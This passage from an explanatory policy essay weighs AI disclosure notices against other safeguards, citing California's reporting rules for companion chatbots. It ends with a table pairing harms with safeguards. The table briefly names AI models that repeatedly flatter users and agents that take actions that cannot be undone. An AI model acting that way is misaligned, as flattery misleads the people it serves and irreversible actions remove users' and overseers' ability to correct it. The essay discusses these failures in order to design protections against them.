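A disclosure can be worth making even if it changes nobody's behaviour, because people have a claim to know some facts about how others treat them. A widow may want to know whether a person or a machine is answering her messages to a bereavement service. If she learns that it is a machine and keeps writing, she has now chosen to confide in one.

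Knowledge also lets people complain or leave. A man who doesn't know that software scored his rental application can't dispute the score. If he does know, he may still be unable to prevent the first refusal, but he can appeal it or apply to a landlord who doesn't use the software.

Some disclosures serve the public more than the user. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to publish how they respond when users express suicidal thoughts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. From July 2027, these companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which has to post the data online. A teenager in distress won't read the reports, but a journalist or regulator can use them to find out which companies are failing their users.

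A notice with a small average effect can still help many people. If it protects one user in 200, it protects 50,000 users of an app with 10 million. But this benefit must outweigh any harm to the other users, such as making them reject good advice.

These are good reasons to disclose, but none justifies leaving out a safeguard that would work better. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of blame-shifting by stating that a warning does not, by itself, release a company from liability.

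### Matching the safeguard to the harm

The table suggests where to start. Many products will need more than one row.

| Type of harm | Safeguard to try first | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts on a false belief, such as that a cloned voice is real | A specific notice before they act | The notice arrives too late |
| A model keeps making the same kind of error, such as flattery | Retrain the model | The fault returns with an update |
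| An agent does something that can't be undone | Block the act, or make the agent work on a copy | Users switch the protection off |
| An expert accepts bad advice without thinking | Ask for the expert's own view first, and allow time for it | The expert also rejects good advice |
| Errors are hidden among too many answers to check | A second checker that flags doubtful answers | The checker makes the same mistakes |
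| A user in distress depends on a companion chatbot | Stop the chatbot claiming to care, and bring in a person during a crisis | Nobody is available to help |
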